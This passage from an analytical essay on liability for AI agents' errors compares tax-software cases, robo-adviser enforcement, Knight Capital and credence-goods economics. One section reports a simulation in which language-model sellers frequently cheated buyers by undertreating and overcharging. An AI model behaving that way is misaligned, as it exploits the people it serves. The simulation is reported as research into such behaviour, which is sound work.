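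The people who sued Tesla, however, were bystanders. They had done nothing wrong and had agreed to no contract, so Tesla could not use their own fault or a contractual cap to reduce their compensation. McGee's share of the fault reduced only what Tesla had to pay. A user who sues an agent's provider is in McGee's position. If McGee were injured in a crash today and sued, his 67% share of the fault would leave him with nothing under Florida's current rule.

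The kind of loss matters even more. Tesla described the jury's $129 million as purely noneconomic, meaning it was for suffering and grief rather than lost money. Users of agents mostly lose money, and the economic loss rule may end their negligence claims before a jury can divide the loss. Claims for lost money are much harder to pursue, as Tesla's own customers found. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court broke up a class action by buyers who said Tesla had misled them about self-driving, because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement. Buyers can still sue individually, but few will do so over $1,400.

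Tesla's argument about incentives also applies to agents. If providers had to pay whenever users missed an error on an approval screen, they might remove the screen. That seems unlikely as long as courts divide the loss by each party's share of the fault, because a provider that removed the screen would take away the user's only chance to catch the error and would probably bear more of the blame.

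### Splitting the loss in case A

Courts can divide the loss by percentage only in some kinds of claim. American courts use comparative fault mainly in negligence and product liability cases, and generally do not reduce damages for breach of contract to reflect the customer's carelessness. German courts do reduce them, while English courts do so only if the provider broke a duty of care that it would have owed even without the contract. A complaints handler, or a provider that wants to settle, can divide the loss in any kind of claim.

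If the user's claim over the $1,400 ticket reaches the stage of dividing the loss, the user and the provider share all the fault, because the airline did nothing wrong.

| Provider's share | Facts that might support it | User recovers in California | In Florida | In Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | The date was prominent, and the user had missed two earlier errors after warnings to read the screen | $462 | $0 | $0 |
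| 50% | The date was easy to read, but nothing pointed out that it differed from the request | $700 | $700 | $0 |
| 80% | The agent wrote "your June flight is ready" above a July date in small type | $1,120 | $1,120 | $0 |

The first row uses the split from *Benavides*, which is not a standard rate. That split reflected McGee's recklessness relative to Tesla's conduct, and a shopper who misses one date has done nothing as reckless. An even split is a better starting point when the screen is clear, because the agent made the mistake and the user ignored an easy and obvious chance to stop it.

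The provider could reduce its share with a message such as "You asked for June, but this flight is in July." A user who approved the ticket after reading that would deserve almost all the blame. As with the strikeouts, if the provider's records show that a user approves every purchase within a second, they are evidence both that the user was careless and that the provider knew the approval screen was not working and left it unchanged.

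The provider's terms may make the percentages irrelevant if a court upholds them. OpenAI's cap for a user on a $20 plan is $240, which is lower than every California sum in the table.

### Why case B gives little ground for a reduction

A claimant is at fault only if they took less care of their own interests than a reasonable person would have. In case B, a reasonable person would have filed the return without checking it, because six hours of study would have cost $150 and brought an expected benefit of $90. McGee, by contrast, could have checked at no expense, and doing so could have saved a life.

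The clause that required the user to verify the agent's work does not make a sensible decision careless. The provider might also argue that the user signed the return. But American taxpayers vouch for a return to the best of their knowledge when they sign it, so a user who has never heard of the credit can sign honestly. The signature also protects the government, which lost nothing here.

The user's share in case B should therefore normally be zero, and a provider that is liable should owe the full $6,000, subject to any valid cap. One exception is a user who answers "no" without thinking when the agent asks whether anyone in the household paid college tuition, since answering correctly requires no knowledge of tax law. If the provider was also careless because its agent ignored a tuition receipt in the uploaded documents that contradicted the answer, a jury could reasonably divide the loss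 equally and award $3,000. Without the receipt, the wrong answer would probably be the only cause, and the provider would owe nothing.

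## Comparing the agent with tax software, automated advisers and trading systems

Tax software is the closest consumer precedent for case B. Long before AI agents, Americans signed tax returns that software had helped them prepare. When the returns were wrong, some taxpayers blamed the software in court, and the software companies had to decide which mistakes they would pay for. Automated investment advisers and trading programs are less similar, but regulators in those fields have made the company that runs the software responsible for controlling it.

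### The American accuracy penalty

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can charge a penalty of 20% on tax that someone underpaid through negligence. It can charge the same penalty if the return understated the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct amount, whichever is greater. Taxpayers avoid the penalty if they had reasonable cause for the mistake and acted in good faith. The most important factor is usually how much effort they made to get the tax right.

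The user in case B owes no such penalty because they paid too much. If the agent had instead claimed a $6,000 credit for which the user did not qualify, the user would have to repay the $6,000 with interest and might also owe a $1,200 penalty. The cases below are about such penalties. They show when judges think a layperson can reasonably rely on software, but they don't decide whether a software company owes its customer anything.

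### Taxpayers who blamed the software

Michael Bunney, the taxpayer in the U.S. Tax Court case *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), claimed deductions he was not entitled to, claimed others twice and left out a taxable gain on a property sale. The IRS wanted $84,080 in tax and a penalty of $16,816. Bunney argued that the return was complicated and that he had used tax software. The court upheld the penalty on the errors he had conceded, because software is "only as good as the information one puts into it". It excused him from the penalty on part of a separate dispute over retirement savings, where the law had been unclear.

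Aileen Lam used TurboTax, Intuit's consumer tax program, and wrongly reported trading losses as losses of her real estate business. In 2010, the U.S. Tax Court accepted that she had acted in good faith but upheld penalties of $1,013.80 and $867.80 for two years, because a prudent person would have asked a professional or at least looked at the IRS website. Lam compared herself with Timothy Geithner, then the Treasury Secretary, who had also blamed TurboTax for mistakes. The comparison did not help her, since the software had worked properly.

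Kurt Olsen did better in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (U.S. Tax Court, 2011). His wife had received interest from a trust, reported on a form the couple had never seen, so he bought a more advanced version of his tax software. He made a mistake entering the details, and the interest did not appear on the return. The IRS sought $9,297 in tax and a $1,859 penalty. The court forgave the penalty because this was an isolated mistake and Olsen had reviewed the return with the software's checking features before he filed it. The decision is not a precedent.

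Marr (2013) argues in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* that the court should have upheld Olsen's penalty and that the facts did not support blaming the software. Marr is right about the facts, since Olsen made the error himself. The decision is more useful as evidence of how much checking a court expects from a careful layperson, in this case a review with the tools the program provided.

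That review has to cover obvious errors. Candice and Randall Busch used software that, by their account, accepted only whole dollars, and their mortgage interest of $21,201.25 became a deduction of $2,120,125. According to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest*, the judge thought even a quick glance at the return would probably have revealed the mistake. The Busches were in much the same position as the user in case A.

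### When the software gives the wrong advice

In most of these cases the taxpayer had put something wrong into the program. Jiaxing Huang, however, complained that the program had misled her. Her parents, who lived abroad, gave her money in 2015 and 2016 to help her move to the United States and buy a house. TurboTax told people who received gifts that "no matter how much or how little, you don't report anything". That was wrong for large gifts from abroad. When Huang learned this in 2018, she filed the missing forms, and the IRS charged her $62,496.25 for one year and $28,742.50 for the other. It later cut the total to $36,495.50.

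In *Huang v. United States* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Huang's claim. The penalty was different from the one in *Bunney*, but it also had a reasonable-cause defense. The judge thought a court could find reasonable cause in her reliance on the program, her inexperience, the complexity of the rules and her prompt correction. The decision only let the claim proceed, and in 2018 another judge of the same court had rejected a defense based on TurboTax after looking at the evidence. The *Huang* decision also cites *Olsen* as support for reliance on software, which stretches a case about a typing error.

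In a similar case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), the IRS conceded that Jinming Zhang's reasonable-cause claim should go forward. Zhang used TurboTax for her 2017 return and did not report $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China. The IRS charged her $71,777, then reduced it to $57,422. Zhang may find it harder to win than Huang because she had studied for a master's degree in accounting.

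### Relying on a human adviser

Taxpayers who relied on a human professional have a better-established defense. They must show that the adviser was competent, that they gave the adviser accurate and complete information, and that they relied on the advice in good faith. Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Tax Court accepted a taxpayer's reliance on a consulting firm's advice about research credits. The opinion ran to 86 pages because the rules were so intricate.

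A user who gives an AI agent the right documents and believes its answer can meet the second and third conditions. It is less clear whether software counts as a competent professional. Huang argued that TurboTax did, and the judge left the question open.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, tells taxpayers not to rely solely on AI because they remain responsible for their returns (*Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, 2024, last updated in January 2026). It cites an informal Washington Post test in which two tax companies' chatbots gave wrong or irrelevant answers to as many as half of 16 complex questions. That test is too old to show how accurate current agents are. Wood (2026), in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*, attributes to the service the view that AI advice is unlikely to excuse a penalty unless a professional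 has vetted it, but the service's advice to consumers does not go that far.

Hiring a human does not excuse every mistake either. In *Woodsum v. Commissioner* (2011), the U.S. Tax Court upheld a $104,295 penalty that the IRS had imposed on a couple after their tax firm left the income from a financial transaction off their return. The Journal of Accountancy explains that the couple had not relied on bad advice, because the firm never advised them that the income was tax-free.

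This distinction matters for agents because they can also leave things out without telling the user. An agent's statement that "you qualify for this credit" at least looks like advice. But if the agent omits an item of income, a court that follows *Woodsum* could uphold the penalty even if it treated the agent as a professional. In *The TurboTax Defense*, Mock and Shurtz call for the Treasury to write detailed rules on when reliance on software is an excuse. Such rules would help more than waiting for further cases like Huang's.

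### What tax-software companies guarantee

Tax-software companies accept some liability for work their customers cannot check. Intuit's *Accuracy* promises to pay any penalty and interest from a TurboTax calculation error, for seven years. H&R Block's *We guarantee your maximum refund. And so much more* makes a similar promise for the company's software, up to $10,000. The summary of the guarantee gives no such limit for returns prepared by the company's human staff.

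These guarantees generally exclude the tax itself. That is reasonable when a customer underpaid, because the customer owed the tax anyway, but much less so when the software misses a credit, because the overpaid tax is then the whole loss. The companies have separate guarantees for refunds that were too small, but those mostly return the customer's fee.

The table applies the guarantees to case B and to the opposite mistake, leaving out interest.

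| Who prepared the return | Agent or preparer claims a wrong credit: $6,000 to repay and a $1,200 penalty | Agent or preparer misses a credit: $6,000 lost |
|---|---|---|
| TurboTax | $1,200, if a calculation error caused the penalty | The purchase price |
| H&R Block software | $1,200, if an arithmetic error caused the penalty | The software fee |
| H&R Block employee | $1,200, if the employee made the error | The preparation fee |
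| Jackson Hewitt employee | $1,200 | Nothing under the accuracy guarantee |

H&R Block's customers must claim the fee in the calendar year they prepared the return, so the user in case B, who found the mistake years later, would not get even the fee. Jackson Hewitt's *Lifetime Accuracy Guarantee* covers up to $20,000 in penalties and interest but excludes the company's online product. A guarantee can also be hard to enforce. *H&R Block made a mistake on my taxes* (Elliott, 2026) describes a customer who faced $14,000 in penalties after a preparer missed a page of retirement income. The company denied his claim twice.

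Intuit pays for calculation errors only if customers double-checked their entries and believe they were correct. This is a sensible division of work because customers can compare the wages on a form with the wages on the screen, and the company is responsible for the arithmetic.

That division does not fit an AI agent, which reads the documents and makes the entries itself. H&R Block's detailed terms for 2024 returns exclude from its guarantee errors in information from any third party, including information imported automatically. If a provider applied the same exclusion to everything its agent read, the guarantee would cover little beyond arithmetic.

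Intuit (2026) already offers AI assistants that can act for customers, and its terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the results. Intuit generally limits its liability to the greater of $100 or the past year's fees. But under the same terms, Intuit has a limited power of attorney to fetch account information from other companies, and acts as the customer's legal agent when it does so. A provider can therefore agree to be a legal agent for one narrow job, though Intuit still disclaims responsibility for errors in the information it fetches.

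### Automated investment advisers

An automated investment adviser, or robo-adviser, asks customers about their finances and goals, then chooses and manages investments for them. In the United States, the firm behind the software must generally register under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, either with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or with a state. It also owes clients a fiduciary duty, which includes disclosing conflicts of interest fully enough for clients to consent to them.

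The firm owes this duty even if the client never speaks to a human. A general clause in which the client agrees that the firm is not a fiduciary has no effect. The law can therefore apply a professional's duties to advice from software by placing them on the company, without treating the software as a person.

The SEC has penalized several robo-advisers for failures that their clients could hardly have noticed:

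- **Wealthfront** told clients that it would watch for wash sales, which are repurchases that can cancel the tax benefit of selling at a loss. The SEC found wash sales in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the program. Wealthfront paid $250,000 in 2018.
- **Schwab** paid $187 million in 2022. The SEC found that it had not told clients that keeping part of their money in cash would reduce their returns in most market conditions, while Schwab earned money from the cash.
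- **Betterment** agreed to pay $9 million in 2023 over its service for selling investments at a loss to reduce clients' tax. Coding errors and other undisclosed limits meant that the software missed some of these losses. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits.

All three firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. Betterment's case most resembles case B, because its software also missed a tax benefit without leaving any visible sign. The average loss was about $160 per account, too little to justify a lawsuit by one client. The SEC could add those losses together and obtain the firm's records. It required the penalty to go to affected clients.

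Clients have much weaker rights of their own under the Act. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that they can cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover their fees, but cannot sue under the Act for damages. A client who wants compensation for a bad investment usually has to rely on state law.

### Whether a general-purpose agent is an investment adviser

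It is unsettled whether these rules apply to a provider whose general-purpose agent gives the same advice. The Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A monthly subscription could count as compensation even if the provider charges nothing extra for investment advice. SEC staff have long read "in the business" broadly, and giving specific advice more than occasionally can be enough.

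The Act excludes genuine publishers, but in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court connected that exclusion to impersonal advice. A newsletter that recommends the same shares to every reader can qualify. An agent that asks about a user's age, savings and plans before recommending particular funds is much harder to describe as a newsletter.

A provider can argue that it sells general software and that users choose to ask about investments. That argument is reasonable if the agent only explains what a bond is, but weak once the provider advertises help with investing or lets the agent place trades. The provider is then doing a robo-adviser's job and should owe the same duties. The Act would still not help the user in case B, because a missed tax credit does not involve securities.

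### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms have had to deal with software that acts faster than anyone can check it. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, started using new trading code, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. Orders sent to that server set off a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the server kept buying and selling even after it had filled the orders.

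Knight Capital's trading system sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost about $460 million. It survived the week only because investors put in $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

Nobody suggested that the sellers who traded with Knight should have noticed its mistake, or that its customers should pay. Knight had chosen the software, installed it and could have switched it off. Before the market opened, its system had also sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning an error, and Knight missed the warning.

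The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the market access rule. Under this rule, a broker that gives customers or its own programs access to an exchange must automatically block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appear to be mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. One of Knight's accounts had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to a control that could stop the trading.

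A bank could set similar limits on payments by AI agents, and neither the agent nor its provider could remove them. A cap on the total amount would not have stopped the $4,000 payment in case C if the user's bills were often that large. A delay on the first payment to an unfamiliar account would have been more useful. But these controls flag unusual amounts and recipients, so they would not detect the missing credit in case B.

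### Canceling obvious mistakes

American exchanges can also cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning trades at prices far from the market price. After the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones. But under the rules for errors affecting many stocks, the New York Stock Exchange canceled Knight's trades in only six stocks, where the price had moved by at least 30%, and Knight had to honor the rest.

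Such a rule does not depend on what anyone knew. It could have reversed the trades in *Quoine*, made at 250 times the market price, without an inquiry into the programmer's knowledge. An online marketplace could adopt a similar rule for an economy seat that an agent bought for ten times the usual fare. The rule would have to set a short deadline for reversing a sale, because sellers need to know when a sale is final. It would not cover the $1,400 ticket in case A, because that price was normal.

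### The investor who sued over an AI-run fund

Rich investors can also struggle to judge what an automated system is doing. Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong businessman, put money into a trading account that Tyndaris, an investment firm, managed with a system called K1. K1 was supposed to read news and social media, predict investors' mood and trade on its predictions. On one day in February 2018, it lost more than $20 million.

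Tyndaris sued Li's company in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees. The company counterclaimed for about $23 million, arguing that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do and how thoroughly it had tested the system. Tyndaris denied this. The parties settled before trial, so the court never decided who should bear the loss.

The counterclaim mainly concerned what people had said about the software. Li's company had to show that Tyndaris had misled it, not that the AI was responsible for anything. The user in case B could make the same kind of argument about an advertisement, as the FTC did against DoNotPay, but years of High Court litigation would be impractical over $6,000.

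### Invented citations in court

Courts have been strict with people who file legal papers citing cases that an AI model invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 for failing to check the AI's work and for standing by the invented cases after others had questioned them. He did not object to the use of AI itself. Under the federal rules, whoever signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into its contents.

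People without lawyers must also sign their court filings. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court dismissed a self-represented man's appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 toward the other side's costs. Of the 24 cases he cited, 22 did not exist. He said he had hired an online consultant to prepare the document and had not known it contained invented cases.

Tax Court Judge Mark Holmes warned in 2026 that a brief with fictitious cases is "a recipe for sanctions", according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Legal Hallucinations and Evidentiary Failures*. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers* reports that another judge questioned an IRS attorney about apparent AI use in a motion the attorney had signed.

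This duty is usually fair because anyone can check whether a case exists, often in a few minutes. A self-represented person would find it much harder to tell whether the AI had left out a case that would have won the argument. The federal rule requires only an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, so judges can treat citing a nonexistent case differently from missing a real one.

### Applying the comparison to case B

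Taxpayers owe the government an accurate return, and litigants owe the court an honest filing. These duties protect the public, and people cannot escape them by hiring someone else, but they do not determine whether the person who did the work must compensate the person who signed. An accountant who carelessly causes a client to pay a tax penalty can owe the client that money, even though the IRS was right to charge the client. A provider might cite *Bunney* or the invented-citation cases to argue that whoever signs a document must bear the cost of its errors, but those cases concern duties to the government and the court. The duty to the government matters even less in case B, where the government lost nothing.

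Professional status makes the greatest practical difference. If a human accountant had carelessly missed the credit, the user could have sued for the full $6,000 as a client. If a robo-adviser had missed a similar tax benefit, the SEC could have intervened. The provider of a general-purpose agent may do the same work while disclaiming professional status. A court should therefore consider what the agent did and how the provider sold it when deciding whether the exception for professional services applies.

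Control also favors the user if the documents were complete. Like Knight, the provider chose when to release its software and could test it first, while the user in case B controlled only what they uploaded. The user's position is much like Bunney's if they left out a document the agent needed, and closer to Huang's if they uploaded it and the agent ignored it.

The provider can probably also absorb $6,000 more easily than the user can, though that does not create a legal claim. Companies can afford to guarantee work like this. Tax companies already include the cost of such guarantees in the price of a product that is far cheaper than an accountant, although even the large ones cap what they pay. A provider could begin by offering the same guarantee for its agent's calculations, then extend it to credits that the uploaded documents clearly support.

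## Deciding which party should carry the duty to check: economics and experiments

Tax-software companies can prevent calculation errors far more cheaply than their customers can, which is a good reason for the companies to pay for the errors that occur. This reasoning follows a general principle in the economic analysis of law, that a loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply.

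The idea comes from Guido Calabresi, an American law professor. Under the Hand formula, a court works out which precautions a company should have taken. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that the court instead ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of precautions with the cost of accidents, and to act on the result. That party would then pay for the accidents and decide which precautions were worth taking.

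In case B that party is the provider, which can measure how often its agent misses the credit.

### One testing program or a million separate checks

Suppose the provider has one million users like the one in case B. A testing program costs $2 million, or $2 per user, and cuts the share of returns with a missed credit from 5% to 4%. That saves each user an average of $60 (1% of $6,000). The table compares the program with the checks that users could arrange themselves.

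| Precaution | Cost per user | Average loss prevented per user | Loss prevented per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider runs the testing program | $2 | $60 | $30 |
| User studies the tax rules for six hours | $150 | $90 | $0.60 |
| Accountant reviews the return | $400 | $270 | $0.68 |

Accountant reviews would prevent the most loss, but a million of them would cost $400 million and save $270 million. The testing program costs $2 million and saves $60 million.

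The provider's advantage depends on how many users it has, because the program costs the same regardless. A provider with 10,000 users would spend $200 per user to save $60 per user, and would need about 33,000 users to break even. If many small providers build on the same model, the least-cost avoider may be the developer, which can test once for all of them.

In case B, the figures count the missed $6,000 credit as a full loss because lawmakers created the credit to get money to people like this user. An economist who cared only about total wealth would put a lower value on preventing the error, since the government keeps the money and society as a whole loses much less than the user does.

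After the tests, the agent still misses the credit in 4% of returns, at an average cost of $240 per user. Under negligence law, a provider that has taken every worthwhile precaution does not pay for those errors. The drawback, as Shavell (1980) explains in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, is that people who escape liability by being careful have no reason to consider the remaining accidents when they decide how much of an activity to do.

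For example, suppose the agent is $100 cheaper than a filing method that never misses the credit. Its users are then $140 worse off on average, but a provider that is liable only for carelessness can still profit from selling it. A provider that had to pay for every missed credit would need to charge about $240 more, and users would choose the other method. Well-informed buyers would choose that method even without strict liability, so strict liability helps most when users do not know the error rate.

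### When both sides can prevent the error

Putting the whole loss on one party weakens the other's reason to be careful. This matters in case A, where both parties can prevent the mistake at very little cost.

Suppose the agent picks the wrong month in 5% of bookings, causing an average loss of $70 per booking. The user can catch 90% of these mistakes with a glance that costs seven cents. The provider can catch 90% by automatically comparing the ticket with the request, at a cost of ten cents. If the provider must refund every wrong ticket, it will run the comparison, but the user has little reason to look. If the user bears every loss, the user will look, but the provider has little reason to run the comparison. Either way, only one of them checks, and the average loss is $7. If both check, and they do not tend to miss the same mistakes, it falls to $0.70.

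Both sides will check only if the law leaves each with something to lose. The user's share of the loss can be small. A user who always paid the first $50 of a wrong ticket would save about 22 cents on average by looking, which is three times the cost of the glance. Comparative fault can have a similar effect if the court correctly judges what a careful user would have done.

In case B, a sensible user would not check the return, whatever share of the loss they bore. The six hours of checking cost $150 and prevent an average loss of $90, so even a user who bears the whole $6,000 is better off filing the return unchecked. Making the user bear half the loss would cost them $3,000 after an error without making errors less common. It still makes sense to leave the loss with a user who never uploaded the document that proved they qualified.

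In case C, the user could compare the two account numbers in three minutes, but software could do it almost instantly for every payment. The provider is therefore better placed to prevent the loss, unless the bank already checks the payee's name.

### How sellers can exploit buyers who cannot judge

Liability can also stop sellers from profiting from what their customers do not know. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" in 1973. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) brought the many later theories into one model, which covers undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging.

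Two possible safeguards are liability and verifiability. Liability here means that the seller must solve the customer's problem. Verifiability means that the customer can see what the seller did, though not whether it was necessary.

| Problem | What the seller does | Example with an AI agent | Does liability prevent it? | Does verifiability prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Provides too little to solve the problem | The provider uses a cheap model that skims the documents and misses a credit | Yes | No |
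| Overtreatment | Provides more than the customer needs | The provider sells a $90 "deep review" for a return with one salary and no deductions | No | No |
| Overcharging | Bills for more than it provided | The provider bills for the deep review but runs the cheap model | No | Yes |

Dulleck and Kerschbamer illustrate the difference with a garage. If its owner gets paid only when the car works, but the customer can't see the repair, the owner will do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, the owner can't bill for work that nobody did, but may still replace a part that was fine. Like the replaced parts, a log of an agent's actions can show that the provider ran the deep review, but a layperson still can't tell whether the return needed one.

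In theory, verifiability alone can be enough to keep a seller's recommendations honest. If a simple service costs the seller $2 and a complex one $6, prices of $6 and $10 earn the seller $4 either way. The seller then gains nothing by recommending the wrong service, and customers can work that out from the prices.

The theory fits AI agents imperfectly because it is about experts who know what the customer needs and may choose to cheat. The provider in case B probably never knew that its agent had missed this credit. But the provider decided how much to spend on testing and on each return, and the user could not see those decisions.

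### An experiment with 936 students

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Students played buyers and sellers in groups of eight for 16 rounds and earned real money. Each buyer had a 50% chance of needing the more expensive of two services, which cost the seller 6 points instead of 2. Buyers saw the prices but did not know which service they needed. A buyer whose service was good enough earned 10 points minus the price, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

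The researchers tested all 16 combinations of four conditions: liability, verifiability, whether buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, and whether sellers competed for buyers. The table gives the results for cases where sellers did not compete and buyers could not recognize them.

| Result | Neither safeguard | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
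| Buyers who chose to trade | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Buyers who needed the expensive service but got the cheap one | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Buyers' average earnings per round | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Liability had a large effect and verifiability had almost none. Without liability, buyers earned less than the 1.6 points they would have received by refusing to trade.

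With verifiability, only about 4% of sellers' prices removed the financial incentive to cheat by earning the same profit on both services. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which earned 4 points on the cheap service and 2 on the expensive one. Even when profits were equal, about 40% of the buyers who needed only the cheap service got the expensive one. Dulleck and colleagues think this is because many sellers cared about how their earnings compared with the buyer's. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 points either way, while the buyer keeps 6 points after the cheap service and only 2 after the expensive one.

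Other market forces were poor substitutes for liability. When buyers could recognize sellers, trade without either safeguard rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. But buyers who needed the expensive service got the cheap one about as often as before. Because buyers knew only their own history, the experiment is weak evidence about public reviews. Competition raised trade to 73% and lowered prices, but the group still achieved only 13% of the possible gains.

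In the liability rounds, the computer removed the seller's option to provide too little. Nobody had to discover the problem, hire a lawyer or persuade a judge. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a perfectly enforced rule, and a real liability rule would achieve less.

### The same market with AI agents

If consumers use agents to hire other companies' agents, the buyers and sellers in such a market could both be software. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In each market, four copies of the model acted as sellers and four as buyers, in a game much like the one the students played.

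The researchers ran 600 markets that lasted one round each. They varied the safeguards and gave the sellers one of three goals or no particular goal:

- **Without safeguards,** almost no buyers traded unless the sellers' goal was to maximize the combined earnings of buyer and seller. Those sellers attracted nearly every buyer, but they charged so little that they lost money.
- **With verifiability,** buyers also traded with sellers that had no particular goal, although those sellers usually cheated. They still avoided sellers whose goal was fairness or their own profit.
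- **With liability,** every buyer traded.

In separate markets that lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers started trading even without liability. But sellers with a selfish goal or no particular goal kept cheating in most cases. Buyers looked at how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. A consumer's shopping agent with the same habit would be easy to exploit.

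These simulations can cheaply find weaknesses in a particular model before anyone loses money. They are much weaker evidence about what a liability law would do, because running one model 600 times is not like observing 600 different companies, and newer models may behave differently. The instructions also told sellers in the markets without liability that they were "not" legally obligated to solve the buyer's problem, which may have encouraged them to cheat. As with the students, liability worked perfectly because the rules of the game guaranteed it. Erlei and Meub did not test liability in the longer markets.

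### A company that can improve its AI and an expert who can check it

In the experiments, no one could check the work before relying on it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) includes such a check in a mathematical model of an AI company and an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who uses its system.

The expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a client. The AI system recommends one of them. Its recommendation is right when it has sound information and no better than a coin toss otherwise. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, which sometimes reveals that it lacks a sound basis. The company can pay to make the system more accurate, but the expert cannot see whether it has done so.

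One of their examples uses these values:

- The risky option is worth 4 to the expert.
- In 30% of cases it causes harm of 20 to the client and costs the expert another 4 in reputation.
- A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of groundless answers.

Suppose the system has sound information half the time. In 1,000 cases, it would recommend the risky option 600 times, and 75 of those recommendations would lead to harm. If the expert checked all 600, only 15 would lead to harm. Whether the expert checks depends on who has to compensate the clients.

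| Who pays for the harm | Expert's total gain without checking | Expert's total gain with checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 600 | 1,120 | The expert checks, and 15 clients suffer harm |
| The AI company | 2,100 | 1,420 | The expert does not check, and 75 clients suffer harm |

So far, it looks better to make the expert pay for the harm, but then the company has no reason to improve the system, because the expert can't see an improvement and won't pay extra for it. If the company has to pay instead, every error it prevents saves it money.

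De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert pay for losses can produce the better overall result only when it leads the expert to make worthwhile checks. Those checks become less valuable as AI improves. In their example, an expert who bears the loss stops checking once the system has sound information about 89% of the time, which makes the system right in about 95% of cases. Making the company pay becomes the better rule before that point.

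They also consider making the company pay only if the expert checked. This encourages the expert to check, but sometimes only to shift the blame to the company. The expert must also be able to prove that they checked, and in some cases what they found. Once the system is so accurate that the expert stops checking, the company pays nothing and again has no reason to improve it. Splitting the loss gives the expert some reason to check and the company some reason to improve the system, but each has less reason than if they bore the whole loss.

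The case for making the company liable depends on the system's accuracy being hidden. If everyone could see it, the expert would pay more for a more accurate system, and making the expert liable would lead the expert to check the right amount and the company to invest the right amount in accuracy. Published error rates could therefore weaken the case for making the company liable, but only if users understood them.

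### When the user cannot check

Suppose that a lay user of a tax agent, unlike this expert, could expose only 30% of groundless answers by checking, the same rate as the user's own check in case B. In the example above, the check would not be worth doing at any level of accuracy if it cost more than about 0.53.

De Chiara and colleagues prove that when checking is not worthwhile, holding the company liable is always at least as good as holding the user liable. The one advantage of user liability is that it encourages the user to check, but in this case the user won't check under either rule. The company still needs a reason to invest, and liability provides one.

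The clients in the main model are separate from the expert, but the user in case B is also the person who suffers the loss. According to the paper, when the decision-maker bears all the harm, having no liability rule is equivalent to making them liable. An American user with no valid claim is therefore already under the rule that works worst for people who cannot check.

The model has only one AI company, which both trains and sells the system, so it cannot show how a provider and a separate developer should divide the loss. It also assumes that buyers correctly judge how accurate the system is and that the company can afford full compensation. Lay users probably judge accuracy less well, so they may buy agents that are not worth the risk.

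### Certificates that few users understand

An alternative is to give users better information. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two competing companies that can each offer a cheap AI service or a slower, more expensive one that makes fewer errors. A company with the better service can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it.

A simplified version of their argument uses the testing program in case B. The tests cost $2 and save $60 per user. If only 3% of users understand a certificate that shows the improvement, those users may each pay up to $60 more, but this averages at most $1.80 across all users. The provider would therefore lose money on the tests, even though they save users 30 times what they cost.

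Zhang and colleagues call the result a "quality trap", in which both companies sell the worse service even though society would be better off if one of them sold the better one. Clearer certificates help because more users understand them. Liability works even if no users understand the certificates, because it makes errors expensive for the company. If the provider had to pay for missed credits, it would compare the $2 with the whole $60.

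A third option is a minimum standard that bans the worse service. This could suit tax returns, where errors are costly and hard to see. But it would also remove a fast, cheap service that works well enough for someone who only wants ideas for a birthday party.

The paper contains no data, so it cannot show how many consumers are in such a trap. It also treats liability as a predictable cost for each use of the worse service, but real compensation depends on which users discover an error and win their claims.

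### What provider liability would cost

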